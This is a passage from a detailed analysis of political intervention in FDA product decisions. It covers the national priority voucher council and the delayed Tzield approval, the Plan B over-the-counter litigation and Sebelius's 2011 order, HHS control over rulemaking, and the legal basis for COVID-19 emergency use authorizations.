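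By November 2026, the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The approved drugs include the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss and Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill Foundayo. The program sped up approval of several drugs by eight months or more.

One official, such as the deputy chief medical officer, chooses the recipients. That official asks the centers for their views and writes a short memorandum on each choice, but does not have to rank the candidates or compare them in detail. Outsiders therefore have little evidence to test the main suspicion about the program, which is that it favored companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by cutting prices. The program also followed the White House's priorities. After Trump signed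 an executive order on psychedelic drugs in April 2026, the FDA gave vouchers to three companies developing psilocybin or methylone. A President may reasonably set health priorities, and a voucher does not lower the standard for approval, but it does determine whose application gets the attention of the agency's leaders.

### The council's rules

That attention came through a review council governed by FDA Staff Manual Guide 2010.23, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026). Makary approved the guide's first version on 5 December 2025 and the current one on 15 January 2026.

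The guide lists nine posts with a place on the council. Four are in the centers: the directors of CDER and CBER and their deputies. The other five are the principal deputy commissioner, the chief medical and scientific officer, that officer's deputy, and two advisers to the commissioner. Anyone with two titles has only one seat, so Prasad could not have voted twice. The guide also counts invited experts, such as the director of the division reviewing the drug, as members.

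The commissioner chairs the council and moderates its discussion with the review team, but doesn't vote on whether a drug deserves approval. This respects the custom of restraint on paper, but offers little protection because most of the named posts are in the commissioner's own office, and their holders may hesitate to vote against the commissioner's evident wishes.

The council meets one to two weeks before the target decision date. The review team presents the issues it has chosen and a preliminary recommendation, and the members present then vote by simple majority. If they tie, the center director decides the council's recommendation. The director then considers both the reviewers' and the council's views, makes a separate recommendation and explains it in writing, even if everyone agrees. Minutes must record who attended, what they discussed and the result of the vote. If the FDA approves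 the drug, it must publish the council's materials with the rest of the file.

These records are better than those left by many informal interventions. The timing is more worrying, because reviewers finish their written reviews after the center director has announced a recommendation. The FDA's review board had criticized that order in the eteplirsen case, and the 2026 guide makes it routine for voucher drugs.

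### Who makes the final decision

Descriptions of the program differ on who decides. McGovern writes that the relevant center kept the final approval decision. The guide says only that the center director gives a "final recommendation", after which the application goes through normal procedures. A memorandum by Michael Davis, who later led CDER, places the power to sign for the diabetes drug Tzield at a lower level, with the director or deputy director of the division that reviewed it.

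The documents are consistent if formal power is distinguished from practical power. The council can only advise, and a voucher does not change who signs the decision. But the center director can take over a decision or tell the division to wait. A council majority therefore could not approve or block a drug by itself, but a determined center director could block one regardless of the council's view.

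### What the reviewers concluded about Tzield

Tzield (teplizumab) is an antibody that dampens the immune attack behind type 1 diabetes. In 2022 the FDA approved it to delay progression from stage 2 of the disease, when people have abnormal blood sugar but do not yet need insulin, to stage 3, when they do. In July 2025 Provention Bio, a subsidiary of Sanofi, asked the FDA to extend its use to people who had recently reached stage 3.

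The main trial, PROTECT, compared Tzield with a placebo in children aged 8 to 17. It measured C-peptide, which the pancreas releases in step with insulin, to show how much insulin patients still made. After 78 weeks, treated children had kept significantly more of their ability to make insulin, by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 trials. But the trial found no significant benefit on any of its four main secondary measures, which covered insulin use, blood sugar control and episodes of low blood sugar. By the end, more than half of the data on insulin use were missing.

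The staff therefore proposed accelerated approval, with C-peptide as the surrogate endpoint. Across six trials, larger effects on C-peptide were associated with better blood sugar control and lower insulin use, though the link was weak among individual patients. The statisticians and physicians agreed this time, although FDA reviewers had split over a similar pattern in the amyloid data for aducanumab.

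Safety was harder to judge. In the pooled trials, 2.5 percent of patients on Tzield had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin, compared with 1.0 percent on placebo. Most cases came long after treatment, and the statisticians thought the drug was unlikely to be the cause. Tzield also roughly doubled the rate of Epstein-Barr virus reactivation, from 2.3 to 4.5 percent. Those cases were usually mild, but after the drug went on sale the agency learned of two severe ones. A 44-year-old man with Down syndrome needed a ventilator and dialysis before he recovered. A 30-year-old man who had received the drug off-label died 18 days after finishing treatment. Nobody had tested him properly for the virus, the autopsy was inconclusive, and the reviewers could not rule out that Tzield had contributed.

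In March 2026 the staff recommended approval, but only for patients aged 8 to 17, because the data on adults were too limited. They also proposed a boxed warning about viral infections. Press reports that the reviewers also favored approval for adults were mistaken, as their written review in FDA's approval file shows.

### How Høeg stopped the approval

Sanofi hadn't applied for the Tzield voucher, and Davis wrote that the review division hadn't asked for it either. BioCentury noted that Davis's account contradicted Makary's statement that review staff had nominated the drugs. The council first voted on Tzield on 28 October 2025, more than five weeks before it had any written rules. On 2 February 2026, a few of the reviewers briefed Makary, Prasad and Tracy Beth Høeg without a vote. The council voted again on 1 and 8 April.

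Høeg, Makary's former special assistant, became acting director of CDER while the application was under review. According to Davis, Høeg objected at all three council votes, citing ketoacidosis, Epstein-Barr virus and cancer. On 9 April she told the reviewers and the head of the Office of New Drugs that she could not approve the application. On 21 April, the day a decision was due, the FDA told the company that it would miss the deadline in order to hold an advisory committee meeting.

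Her position had some scientific support. The drug had not yet been shown to improve patients' daily lives, and the FDA had warned the company in 2018 that C-peptide was "not a well-validated surrogate". The trials had generally followed patients for only one or two years, which is short for detecting cancer. The agency's blood cancer specialists called viral reactivation a clear risk of treatment. The new use would also expose many more children to the drug. A cautious director could reasonably have wanted outside experts to weigh these concerns in public, which is what critics of the aducanumab decision thought the FDA should have done.

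Her handling of the case is much harder to defend. On 3 April, CDER's drug safety office received a request, which Davis attributes to Høeg, to examine five reports of tumors and other abnormal growths in patients who had taken teplizumab. She told the reviewers her decision six days later, before the office had finished. In a memorandum completed on 14 April, the office found no basis for blaming the drug directly but could not rule out an indirect contribution. It supported the staff's plan for stronger warnings and continued monitoring.

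Høeg also left no written analysis in the administrative file, according to Davis. The January guide required a center director to give written reasons after the council voted, and by then the council had voted three times. That requirement seems to have applied even if she was still waiting for the advisory committee and had no final recommendation to explain.

| Step | January 2026 guide | Tzield |
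|---|---|---|
| Entering the program | The company applies, or FDA reviewers or leaders nominate the drug | Neither the company nor the review division asked for a voucher |
| Council vote | One to two weeks before the target date | Three votes, the first before any written rules |
| Center director's view | Written recommendation with reasons | Objections in meetings, but no written review in the file |
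| After the vote | The application returns to the normal process | Høeg refused to approve it and planned an advisory committee |

The reviewers also had nothing they could appeal to the commissioner's office, because Høeg had not issued a written decision. Sanofi had nothing to appeal either, because the FDA had neither approved nor refused the application.

### Sanofi's request and Makary's denial

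In May, the news outlet STAT reported that Sanofi had asked the FDA to take Tzield (teplizumab) out of the voucher program. Sanofi would not discuss its talks with the agency, but it told BioSpace that more than 1,000 patients had received the drug over 30 years of development, and that nobody had established that it caused the three cancers seen during development or the one reported death.

Leaving the program would have taken the application away from the council but not from Høeg, who would still have run CDER. The voucher had its main effect earlier, by putting Tzield in front of the agency's leaders three times. A division would normally handle a new use for an existing drug, and the leaders might never have discussed it. BioCentury is right that the process helped political appointees intervene, even though Høeg's power to block the drug came from her post.

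The day before BioSpace covered the dispute, Makary told CNBC that every decision to accept or reject a product "on my watch" had followed the recommendation of the primary review team. This was literally true of Tzield, since the FDA had not yet accepted or rejected it, but a delay can keep a drug from patients as effectively as a rejection. The claim also doesn't fit other reported cases. BioSpace's *Sanofi requests removal of Tzield from CNPV program after Høeg gets involved* cites the melanoma treatment RP1, which the agency rejected in July 2025. Several news outlets reported that CBER's staff had agreed RP1 should be approved and that Richard Pazdur, the FDA's longtime cancer chief, had opposed them.

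### Davis's memorandum and the approval

Høeg was dismissed in May, the same month Makary resigned. Davis, her deputy, became acting director and reopened the question. He read the staff's reviews and the specialists' reports, met the reviewers and set out his conclusions in a memorandum he signed on 12 June 2026.

He supported the reviewers' unanimous recommendation. He wrote that their work had been thorough, and that every review had found that the drug had a significant effect on an accepted surrogate and that labeling and further study could manage its risks. He also canceled Høeg's plan for an advisory committee. None of the reviews had suggested that one would help, and a meeting would take time and resources from the agency and the company.

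The reasons for approval are stronger than those for skipping the committee. Reviewers who already agree unanimously have little reason to ask for outside advice, so the fact that they didn't ask does not show that the advice would have been useless. Still, the FDA was not required to hold a meeting, and after two missed target dates, further delay would have harmed children who had just reached stage 3. They quickly lose their remaining ability to make insulin, and the drug cannot restore it.

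The memorandum was also written by Høeg's successor, Davis, after she had left. Davis acknowledged that he could not explain her reasoning in detail because she had not written it down. He reported that each council meeting ended in a vote, but he did not give the results, so his account does not show whether Høeg was defying the council or had majority support.

Mahtab Niyyati, the reviewing division's acting associate director, who had led the review team, signed the approval letter about two and a half hours after Davis signed his memorandum. The FDA granted accelerated approval for patients aged 8 to 17, with the boxed warning the staff had wanted, and required the company to finish a placebo-controlled trial by June 2029. In its announcement, FDA (2026) called the drug the first disease-modifying therapy for new stage 3 diabetes.

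The review took almost 11 months. The voucher program was meant to save most of a year, but it saved no time compared with the original target date of 21 January 2026, which was set before the voucher. The company submitted a large amount of new information in November, which accounts for three months of the delay, and the safety reports needed careful study.

### The argument over the program

The FDA defends the voucher program by arguing that it speeds up reviews without lowering standards. Reviewers reach their own recommendations, the centers keep the power to approve, and a voucher drug has to meet the same legal test as any other. The agency compares the council to a hospital tumor board, where specialists from different fields discuss a difficult case. That is a sensible way to bring experience to a hard decision. The 12 approvals also suggest that the process usually moved quickly.

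The comparison to a tumor board is weaker than it sounds. Tumor board members bring different kinds of medical expertise to a patient, but several members of the voucher council held their seats because they advised the commissioner, regardless of what they knew about the disease in question.

Peter Stein, who used to oversee drug reviews as head of the Office of New Drugs, called a review of one to two months almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The likely danger is that reviewers with so little time will find fewer problems or have less chance to argue when a superior disagrees. Tzield's review avoided the first danger only because it ran past its shortened deadline of 21 November. The agency received the report of the 30-year-old's death on 27 October 2025, less than four weeks before that deadline. A decision by the deadline would have left little time for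 the specialist reviews that led to the boxed warning.

Drug companies had mixed views of the pilot. RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reported that industry groups asked the FDA to be more open about the pilot and to explain how it would become a full program. At a public hearing in June 2026, company representatives suggested improvements while several other observers criticized the whole initiative, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA's CNPV program*. Companies had good reason to want clearer rules, since Sanofi had received a voucher it never requested and then reportedly tried to give it back.

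The council had apparently stopped meeting by the time of the hearing. Davis said its votes took place "before May 2026". In November, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the program and that career scientists were again overseeing the timelines for the drugs still in it. One source told Reuters that FDA leaders were keeping applications open without advancing them. The health department denied that the program had ended and said the FDA was using feedback from the hearing to refine it.

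The agency has issued no new vouchers since Makary left, but it has approved five more drugs that already had vouchers. According to Reuters, the two most recently approved never went before the council. One of them, the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, moved at a pace typical for breakthrough cancer treatments under the FDA's existing procedures. This suggests that the agency can review an important drug quickly without a vote by the commissioner's advisers.

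### How the departures changed the outcome

Makary, Høeg and Prasad attended the February briefing on Tzield, and all three had left the FDA by the end of May. BioSpace's *Sanofi wins type 1 diabetes nod for Tzield* reported that the outcome of the company's request to leave the program was unclear, though the approval had made the request largely moot. The reviewers got their approval because someone else now held the director's post, not because they had won an appeal or produced a new trial.

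Høeg's block was also unusually easy to undo. She had signed nothing, so Davis had no decision to revoke and let the division proceed. A signed approval, like the one for eteplirsen, is hard to withdraw. An unwritten veto is hard to challenge while the official who imposed it is in office, but it may last no more than a few weeks after the official leaves.

*Tzield approval another sign Makary era over*, an article from BioCentury, treated the decision as evidence that the agency's new leaders were departing from Makary's approach. The reviewers welcomed the change, but it gave them no new protection. Peter Marks's forced departure in 2025 had brought in a center director who overruled vaccine reviewers, and Høeg's dismissal in 2026 brought in one who backed the diabetes reviewers. Whoever can remove a center director can therefore change the outcome for a product without reading the application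 or signing a decision on it.

Acting appointments make this easier. Davis had a director's full powers months before he got the permanent post. An acting head who hopes to keep the job also has a reason to please the people who will choose the permanent head, whether they want the reviewers supported or overruled.

Brenner has since replaced Diamantas, Makary's acting successor, who submitted a resignation effective 4 December, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). If the health department is right that the pilot continues, Brenner could reconvene the council and chair it herself.

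## The health secretary and the Plan B decision

Commissioners intervened in decisions about individual products long before Makary set up the voucher council. In 2004 senior FDA officials refused to let stores sell the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription, although the agency's reviewers and outside advisers had favored allowing it. In 2011 the reviewers and the commissioner agreed to lift the remaining restrictions on a newer version, but the health secretary ordered the FDA to keep them. The same federal judge ruled against the government in both cases.

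### The test for nonprescription sale

Plan B contains levonorgestrel, a synthetic hormone that works mainly by stopping the ovary from releasing an egg. It works best within 24 hours of unprotected sex and loses its effect after about 72 hours. The FDA approved it in 1999 for sale by prescription, so a woman had to see a doctor and then get to a pharmacy within those 72 hours.

A drug needs a prescription if it is not safe to use without medical supervision. The FDA lifts that requirement when it finds that the requirement is not needed to protect public health and that people can use the drug safely and effectively by following the label. Companies usually run two kinds of study to show this. In a label comprehension study, volunteers read the label and answer questions about it. In an actual use study, people obtain the drug much as they would in a store, and researchers record whether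 they take it correctly.

A drug's manufacturer can apply to sell it without a prescription, or anyone else can request the change in a citizen petition. In February 2001, 66 health organizations petitioned the FDA to make Plan B available without a prescription to women of all ages. The manufacturer, Women's Capital Corporation, applied for the same change in April 2003. The FDA considered the two requests together, and the petition later allowed a court to hear the dispute.

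### Galson's refusal in 2004

In December 2003, two FDA advisory committees jointly voted 23 to 4 to recommend selling Plan B without a prescription. They also voted 27 to 1 that the company's findings on how people used the drug applied to the wider population, including adolescents.

The commissioner's office had tried to shape the panel. CDER normally proposes committee members and sends the names up for clearance. This time the commissioner's office rejected many of CDER's nominees and proposed its own, according to testimony described in *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), federal judge Edward Korman's opinion in the later lawsuit. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, testified that many of the new candidates were active in the anti-abortion movement and had little experience of clinical trials. The commissioner's office appears to have proposed at least two of the few members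 who raised doubts about the data.

On 6 May 2004 Steven Galson, CDER's acting director, rejected the application. He explained his reasons in a memorandum and in interviews for *Decision Process to Deny Initial Application for Over-the-Counter Marketing* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Galson thought adolescents' judgment develops so quickly that data on older teenagers could not show how younger ones would behave. The company's actual use study enrolled 585 people, but only 29 were aged 14 to 16 and none were younger. Galson also feared that easy access to Plan B might lead younger girls to take more sexual risks.

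Galson had some support. The head of the FDA's pediatric office agreed that younger adolescents needed separate analysis, and one reviewer thought the study was too small to assess risky behavior. The other reviewers had already tried to answer these concerns by examining five more studies with over 11,000 participants, about 1,000 of them aged 16 or younger. They concluded that access to emergency contraception did not increase unprotected sex or sexually transmitted disease. Galson replied that some of these studies did not represent the general population and that participants in others had received more instruction than they would in a store. According to the reviewers, participants in the two largest studies had received little more information than was in the package insert.

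John Jenkins, who directed the Office of New Drugs and would oppose the eteplirsen approval 12 years later, had a more basic objection. He thought Galson's concern was whether adolescents make sensible decisions about sex, when the FDA's task was to judge whether a girl who had already had unprotected sex could use the drug correctly.

### What GAO found unusual

GAO concluded that the FDA had followed its general procedures but that four aspects of the review were unusual. The directors of the two review offices, who would normally have signed the decision, disagreed with it and did not sign it. Jenkins did not sign it either. Senior managers were more involved than in other applications of this kind. Officials gave conflicting accounts of when management had made the decision. Galson acknowledged that the FDA had never before refused nonprescription sale because of adolescents' cognitive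 development.

The investigators also compared Plan B with the 67 other prescription-to-nonprescription decisions the FDA made from 1994 to 2004. Joint advisory committees considered 23 applications in that period, and Plan B was the only one the FDA refused after a favorable vote.

The FDA disputed three of these findings. It argued that senior managers often take part in controversial decisions, citing thalidomide, which an earlier CDER director had approved for leprosy in 1998 over the reviewers' objections. This reply has some merit, since Galson had the power to sign and an unusual decision can still be lawful. But GAO had examined only events inside the FDA and between the agency and the company, not any contact between FDA officials and the White House.

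In the lawsuit, Kweder testified that Janet Woodcock, then a senior FDA official, had told her the White House was involved in the decision and that many of its constituents would be unhappy to see Plan B sold without a prescription. Jenkins testified that Galson had doubted he could keep his job if he did not go along with the refusal. Woodcock and Galson denied to GAO that they had told staff in December 2003 that the application would be rejected. Galson said nobody had directed his decision, but admitted he had been "90 percent sure" of it by January, months before the reviewers finished.

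### Two years of delay

In July 2004 the manufacturer, by then Barr Pharmaceuticals, narrowed its request to nonprescription sale to women aged 16 and older, with pharmacists checking identification. By January 2005 Galson was ready to approve nonprescription sale to those aged 17 and older. Lester Crawford, the acting commissioner, then took the decision away from him. Galson knew of no other case of a commissioner doing this to a head of CDER.

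Crawford did nothing with the application for seven months. Two senators blocked his confirmation as commissioner until the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, promised that the FDA would act by 1 September 2005. The Senate confirmed Crawford in July. In late August he postponed the decision again to ask the public whether the FDA needed a new regulation before it could set an age limit. Susan Wood, the agency's assistant commissioner for women's health, resigned in protest. The FDA received about 47,000 comments, paid a company to summarize them and eventually decided it did not need a new regulation.

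By then Crawford had left, and his successor, Andrew von Eschenbach, also needed the Senate's approval. The day before his confirmation hearing, the FDA announced that it could approve sale to women aged 18 and older within weeks. It approved the sale on 24 August 2006, on condition that pharmacies kept the drug behind the counter.

### The 2009 ruling

The plaintiffs, who included women's health advocates, parents and teenage girls, had sued in January 2005. A federal court can set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or capricious. Relying on earlier cases, Korman reasoned that political pressure makes a decision invalid if it was meant to make the agency consider factors that the statute does not allow, and if it succeeded.

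The judge found that the FDA had acted in bad faith. The evidence included the White House's role, the two confirmation fights and a decision apparently made before the scientific reviews were complete. The government denied bad faith but offered no evidence to rebut the plaintiffs' case, and it invoked a privilege for internal deliberations to keep documents from the plaintiffs.

On 23 March 2009 Korman ordered the FDA to let 17-year-olds buy Plan B without a prescription, and gave it 30 days to comply. FDA officials had already agreed that 17-year-olds could use it safely. Von Eschenbach had chosen 18 because he thought pharmacists would find that limit easier to enforce, but they can enforce either limit by checking the birth date on an identity card.

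Korman sent the question of younger girls back to the agency. He wrote that Congress had given that decision to the FDA, not to a judge, and that the new President had nominated new leaders who might assess the evidence fairly.

### Sebelius's order

In July 2009 the FDA approved Plan B One-Step, a one-pill version of Plan B, and allowed its sale without a prescription from age 17. In February 2011 its manufacturer, Teva, asked the FDA to remove the age limit. Teva had tested whether girls aged 12 to 17, half of them 14 or younger, understood the label. Between 83 and 96 percent of the girls understood each of six key points, such as when to take the pill and that it does not prevent sexually transmitted disease. The younger girls scored up to 10 percentage points lower on four of the six.

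CDER concluded that the product met the standard for nonprescription sale, and the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed. On 7 December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered her to refuse it. The FDA sent Teva a complete response letter the same day.

In *Statement by U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Secretary Kathleen Sebelius*, Sebelius accepted that the drug was safe and effective "with appropriate use". She objected that Teva had not shown that every girl who could buy it would understand the label. About 10 percent of girls can become pregnant by the age of 11.1, she wrote, and Teva's studies did not cover every age at which girls could buy the drug. Because the youngest girls think and behave differently from older teenagers, she concluded that the data did not "conclusively establish" that the drug should be available to everyone.

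The commissioner responded publicly to the health secretary the same day. In *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step*, Hamburg (2011) wrote that she had reviewed the data herself and found "adequate and reasonable, well-supported, and science-based evidence" for unrestricted sale. CDER's experts, including pediatricians and obstetrician-gynecologists, had reached the same view. Hamburg said she was refusing the application because the secretary had directed her to.

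Sebelius's question was relevant, because nonprescription sale depends on whether buyers can follow the label. But the regulations do not require conclusive proof. The FDA had told Teva that it did not need to fill a quota of 11- to 13-year-olds in its actual use study, because so few girls of that age would need the drug. Cynthia Harper, one of the study's investigators, later told the court that even an enormous effort would have found too few 11-year-olds to support any conclusion. Sebelius therefore refused the drug for lack of data that the FDA had excused Teva from collecting and that Teva probably could not have produced.

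She also did not explain why her order covered 14-, 15- and 16-year-olds. Teva had data on them, but the order still required them to see a doctor because of what was unknown about 11-year-olds.

President Obama supported Sebelius. He said she could not be confident that a girl of 10 or 11 should be able to buy the drug "alongside bubble gum or batteries". Many parents may well have felt the same way, but Sebelius had not identified any harm the pill would do to a girl of that age.

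### Why the citizen petition mattered

Teva could have challenged the refusal in a federal court of appeals, but chose to keep negotiating with the FDA. As a district judge, Korman could review the denial of a citizen petition but not the refusal of a company's application.

When Sebelius issued her order, the FDA had still not ruled on the 2001 petition, which Korman had sent back nearly three years earlier. The agency denied it five days later. In his 5 April 2013 judgment in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, Korman reasoned that the order had made the denial inevitable. The petition lacked the same data on young girls that Sebelius had found missing from Teva's application, so the FDA could not grant the petition after refusing the application. He therefore could not judge the denial fairly without also judging the order.

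The FDA's letter to the petitioners supports this reading. In it, the agency told them they needed studies like Teva's, which its own scientists had found sufficient. But Sebelius had just ruled those studies inadequate, so the petitioners would have lost even with such studies.

### The departures from FDA policy

An agency may change its policies if it acknowledges and explains the change. Korman found that Sebelius had made the FDA depart from several of its policies without doing either.

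The FDA had often used data on older patients to support approval for younger ones, including for other contraceptives. When it did not want children to take a nonprescription drug, it normally said so on the label and let stores sell the drug to anyone. For example, it had approved the heartburn drug Prilosec OTC and the weight-loss drug Alli only for adults, but had not required pharmacists to check buyers' ages. The agency had also doubted for decades that the law allowed a class of nonprescription drugs that only pharmacists could sell. In 2006, less than a month before the FDA put Plan B behind the counter, its lawyer told Korman that no such option existed.

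The government replied that the FDA had no fixed policy on applying adult data to children. It cited a study of 166 products in which the agency had declined to do so for 29. Korman pointed out that the agency had therefore applied adult data, at least in part, for more than 80 percent of the products. The study does not help either side much, because it concerned whether drugs work in children, not whether children can follow a label. Korman had stronger evidence in the FDA's handling of Plan B One-Step, where the agency's scientists had been willing to rely on data from 14-year-olds when assessing use by younger girls.

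The government also asked the judge to defer to the FDA's scientific expertise, as courts usually do. He refused, because the FDA's experts had wanted to approve the drug and Sebelius had no comparable expertise.

### Could the secretary take the decision back?

Korman doubted that Sebelius had the power to give the order. He read the phrase "the Secretary, through the Commissioner" in the 1988 law as preventing a secretary from refusing a drug on her own. He also relied on the written delegation that gave the commissioner the secretary's powers over drugs. The government had not mentioned this document, and he learned of it from Mary Pendergast, a former FDA official who submitted a declaration for the plaintiffs.

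He also noted that only the President can dismiss a commissioner. If Hamburg had refused to obey, President Obama would have had to dismiss her or overrule Sebelius.

The opposing argument is at least as strong. Under the department's usual approach, officials who delegate a power can still use it. Sebelius also literally acted through the commissioner, by directing Hamburg to refuse the application. Korman's reading works only if the law also requires the commissioner to agree, and its text includes no such requirement.

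Judge Korman did not have to decide whether Sebelius had the power to overrule the FDA. He wrote that it was "hardly clear" that she had it, but that if she did, she had used it arbitrarily.

### The order, the appeal and the settlement

Korman gave the FDA 30 days to make levonorgestrel emergency contraceptives available without a prescription, an age limit or any restriction on where stores could sell them. If the agency truly believed that the one-pill and two-pill versions differed significantly, it could limit the change to the one-pill version. The government had asked to start a formal rulemaking instead, but after 12 years of what he called an "administrative agency filibuster", Korman would not allow more delay.

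The government appealed and asked Korman to suspend the order, but he declined. Meanwhile, Teva agreed with the FDA to sell Plan B One-Step to buyers aged 15 and older who could show identification. On 10 June 2013, the government offered to comply with the judgment by approving Plan B One-Step for unrestricted sale, and said it would drop its appeal if Korman accepted the plan.

Two days later Korman (2013), in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, accepted the government's proposal with some irritation. The two-pill version would stay under the old restrictions, and the FDA might give Teva three years of exclusive rights to unrestricted sale, which he feared would keep prices high for poor women. He thought Teva stood to benefit from the plaintiffs' victory even though it had not appealed.

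| Date | Who could buy without a prescription | What brought the change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | Women 18 and older | FDA approval during a confirmation fight |
| 2009 | Women 17 and older | Korman's first ruling |
| Spring 2013 | Buyers 15 and older, for Plan B One-Step | Teva's agreement with the FDA |
| June 2013 plan | Anyone, for Plan B One-Step | Korman's second ruling |

Because the government dropped its appeal, no higher court ruled on the secretary's power. A later secretary who issued a similar order would face Korman's doubts about that power, but not a binding decision against it.

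### Azar and the power to sign rules

A secretary can also control the FDA without intervening in decisions about particular products. In a memorandum of 15 September 2020, Alex Azar reserved for himself the power to sign new rules and canceled every earlier delegation of that power within the department. The commissioner or, more often, a lower official had typically signed FDA rules, according to National Law Review's *A New Policy by HHS Secretary Alex Azar Will Prevent FDA* (2020).

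The department had a plausible reason for the change. Opponents of some rules, including the one that extended the FDA's tobacco powers to e-cigarettes, had argued in court that the officials who signed them lacked the authority to do so. A secretary's signature would remove that argument. The department also said the change would prevent "potential future abuse of authority", according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Secretary to Sign All Rules in Bid to Stem Litigation* (2020).

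The timing made people suspicious because the administration was pressing for a COVID-19 vaccine before the end of the year. FDAnews' *HHS Says Memo Won’t Take Power From the FDA* reported that the department insisted the memorandum was a "housekeeping action" unrelated to vaccine decisions. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner, called it "the wrong move at the wrong time", according to FDAnews.

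The department was right that the memorandum covered rules and not product approvals. It had also given an assurance that the new signature would not bring additional review, but a few months later its lawyers used the memorandum to make the FDA withdraw its notice of fees for makers of nonprescription drugs.

Azar's successor, Xavier Becerra, restored the FDA's power to issue its own rules in August 2021. His notice, *Food and Drug Administration; Delegation of Authority* (Federal Register, 2021), kept the secretary's right to approve rules that raise highly significant public issues. But any rule the FDA issues without that approval counts conclusively as one that did not need it. Outsiders, such as a company asking a court to strike down a rule, therefore cannot enforce the approval requirement, which is a matter between the secretary and the commissioner.

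### The decision on laboratory tests

The department also limited what the FDA could regulate. Many medical laboratories design and run their own tests, and the FDA's authority over these tests was in dispute. In 2020 the department announced that the agency could not require laboratories to submit such tests for review before use without first issuing a formal rule with public notice and comment. The department's top lawyer had set out the legal analysis in a memorandum to the commissioner that June.

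The law firm Sidley (2021) described this as the department resolving a dispute over jurisdiction by ordering the FDA to stand down. The order did not concern the accuracy of any particular test, so it was not an override like Sebelius's, but it was broader, affecting a whole class of products. The FDA now needed a rule before it could require review of these tests, and under Azar's memorandum only the secretary could sign one.

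### Influence through appointments

A secretary can also affect products by influencing who holds the FDA's senior posts, as Marks's departure from CBER after disagreements with Kennedy showed. Brenner, the new acting commissioner, was Kennedy's adviser immediately before taking the post, according to Scripps News' *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner* (2026). She became acting commissioner two weeks after President Trump withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination, as CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* (2026) reported.

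The FDA official who ordered a delay in the Novavax decision in 2025 had ties to Health Secretary Kennedy, but those ties do not prove that he asked for the delay. A secretary who chooses officials with similar views may get the decisions he wants without asking for them.

### Signed orders and informal pressure in court

Korman ruled against the government in both Plan B cases, but the plaintiffs needed far more evidence to win the first. They had to question FDA officials under oath about White House pressure while the government fought to keep its documents private. Some of their best evidence was secondhand, such as Kweder's account of what Woodcock had told her. The first ruling came more than four years after they sued.

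Sebelius had signed an order that gave her reasons, and Korman ruled 16 months later. He thought her motive was "obviously political", since she had acted shortly before an election year, but she never testified and he did not need to prove it. He went through her explanation sentence by sentence and found it inadequate on its own terms. The signed order also made clear who was responsible. When he asked whether Teva's studies were inadequate for all girls under 17 or only for those under 12, the government's lawyer replied that the commissioner could not say, because the secretary had made the decision.

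A better explanation might have saved the order. Sebelius could have announced that the department would now require data on every age group for nonprescription drugs, acknowledged that this was a new policy, and explained the reasons for it. A judge would have found the order much harder to call arbitrary, even if her motive had been the same.

The plaintiffs were also lucky to have a case, because the FDA had still not ruled on their petition by December 2011. Without a pending petition, Teva would have been the obvious party to challenge the order. A company that depends on the FDA for its other products may prefer to negotiate, as Teva did.

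Informal pressure is hardest to challenge when it produces only a delay. The Plan B plaintiffs accused the FDA of unreasonably delaying a decision on their petition, but they dropped that claim after the agency denied the petition, because there was no longer a delay for the court to end. In 2025, the FDA approved Novavax's vaccine only about six weeks after the deadline, so a lawsuit over that delay would have become moot almost as soon as it was filed.

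## Emergency authorizations during COVID-19

Judge Korman could strike down the Plan B decisions as arbitrary, but Congress gave judges much less power over emergency use authorizations (EUAs). Under the statute, EUA decisions are "committed to agency discretion", which generally keeps courts from reviewing them.

The FDA used this power heavily during COVID-19, issuing more than 400 authorizations by March 2021, according to Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021). Most drew little attention. Four decisions from 2020 and 2021 drew more, and political leaders had a strong interest in the outcome of each.

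### How an emergency authorization works

An emergency authorization starts outside the FDA. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* requires the secretary of homeland security, defense or health to identify an actual or potential threat of a specified kind, such as a chemical attack or a disease that endangers national security. The health secretary then declares that the threat justifies emergency authorizations. For COVID-19, Health Secretary Alex Azar identified the threat on 4 February 2020 and made the declaration for drugs and biological products on 27 March.

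The declaration does not authorize any product. For that, the FDA must conclude that:

- the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease;
- it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" against it;
- the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved alternative is available.

Ordinary approval requires substantial evidence from well-controlled trials. For an emergency authorization, the FDA considers all the available evidence, and data from such trials must be included only "if available". Laboratory results and reports on a few patients can therefore be enough. As far as circumstances allow, the FDA must also consult the heads of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the health department's preparedness chief, but none of them can veto an authorization.

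The secretary has delegated to the commissioner the power to issue authorizations, as FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19; Availability* (2026) notes. Early in the pandemic, the chief scientist normally signed them, which was awkward because the chief scientist also chairs the board that hears scientific appeals from staff. Staff Manual Guide 1410.21 now lets center directors sign as well. Pink Sheet's *Who Can Sign US FDA EUAs?* reported the addition of center directors and deputies around the time Peter Marks signed an authorization for the monkeypox vaccine in 2022.

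The FDA must review each authorization periodically. It can revise or revoke one if the emergency has ended, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if public health or safety requires it. The statute does not require a hearing first, whereas a company can demand one before the FDA withdraws an ordinary approval. Authorizations also end when the secretary's declaration does. According to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*, the declaration for COVID-19 drugs and biological products will end on 29 June 2027, more than seven years after Azar made it.

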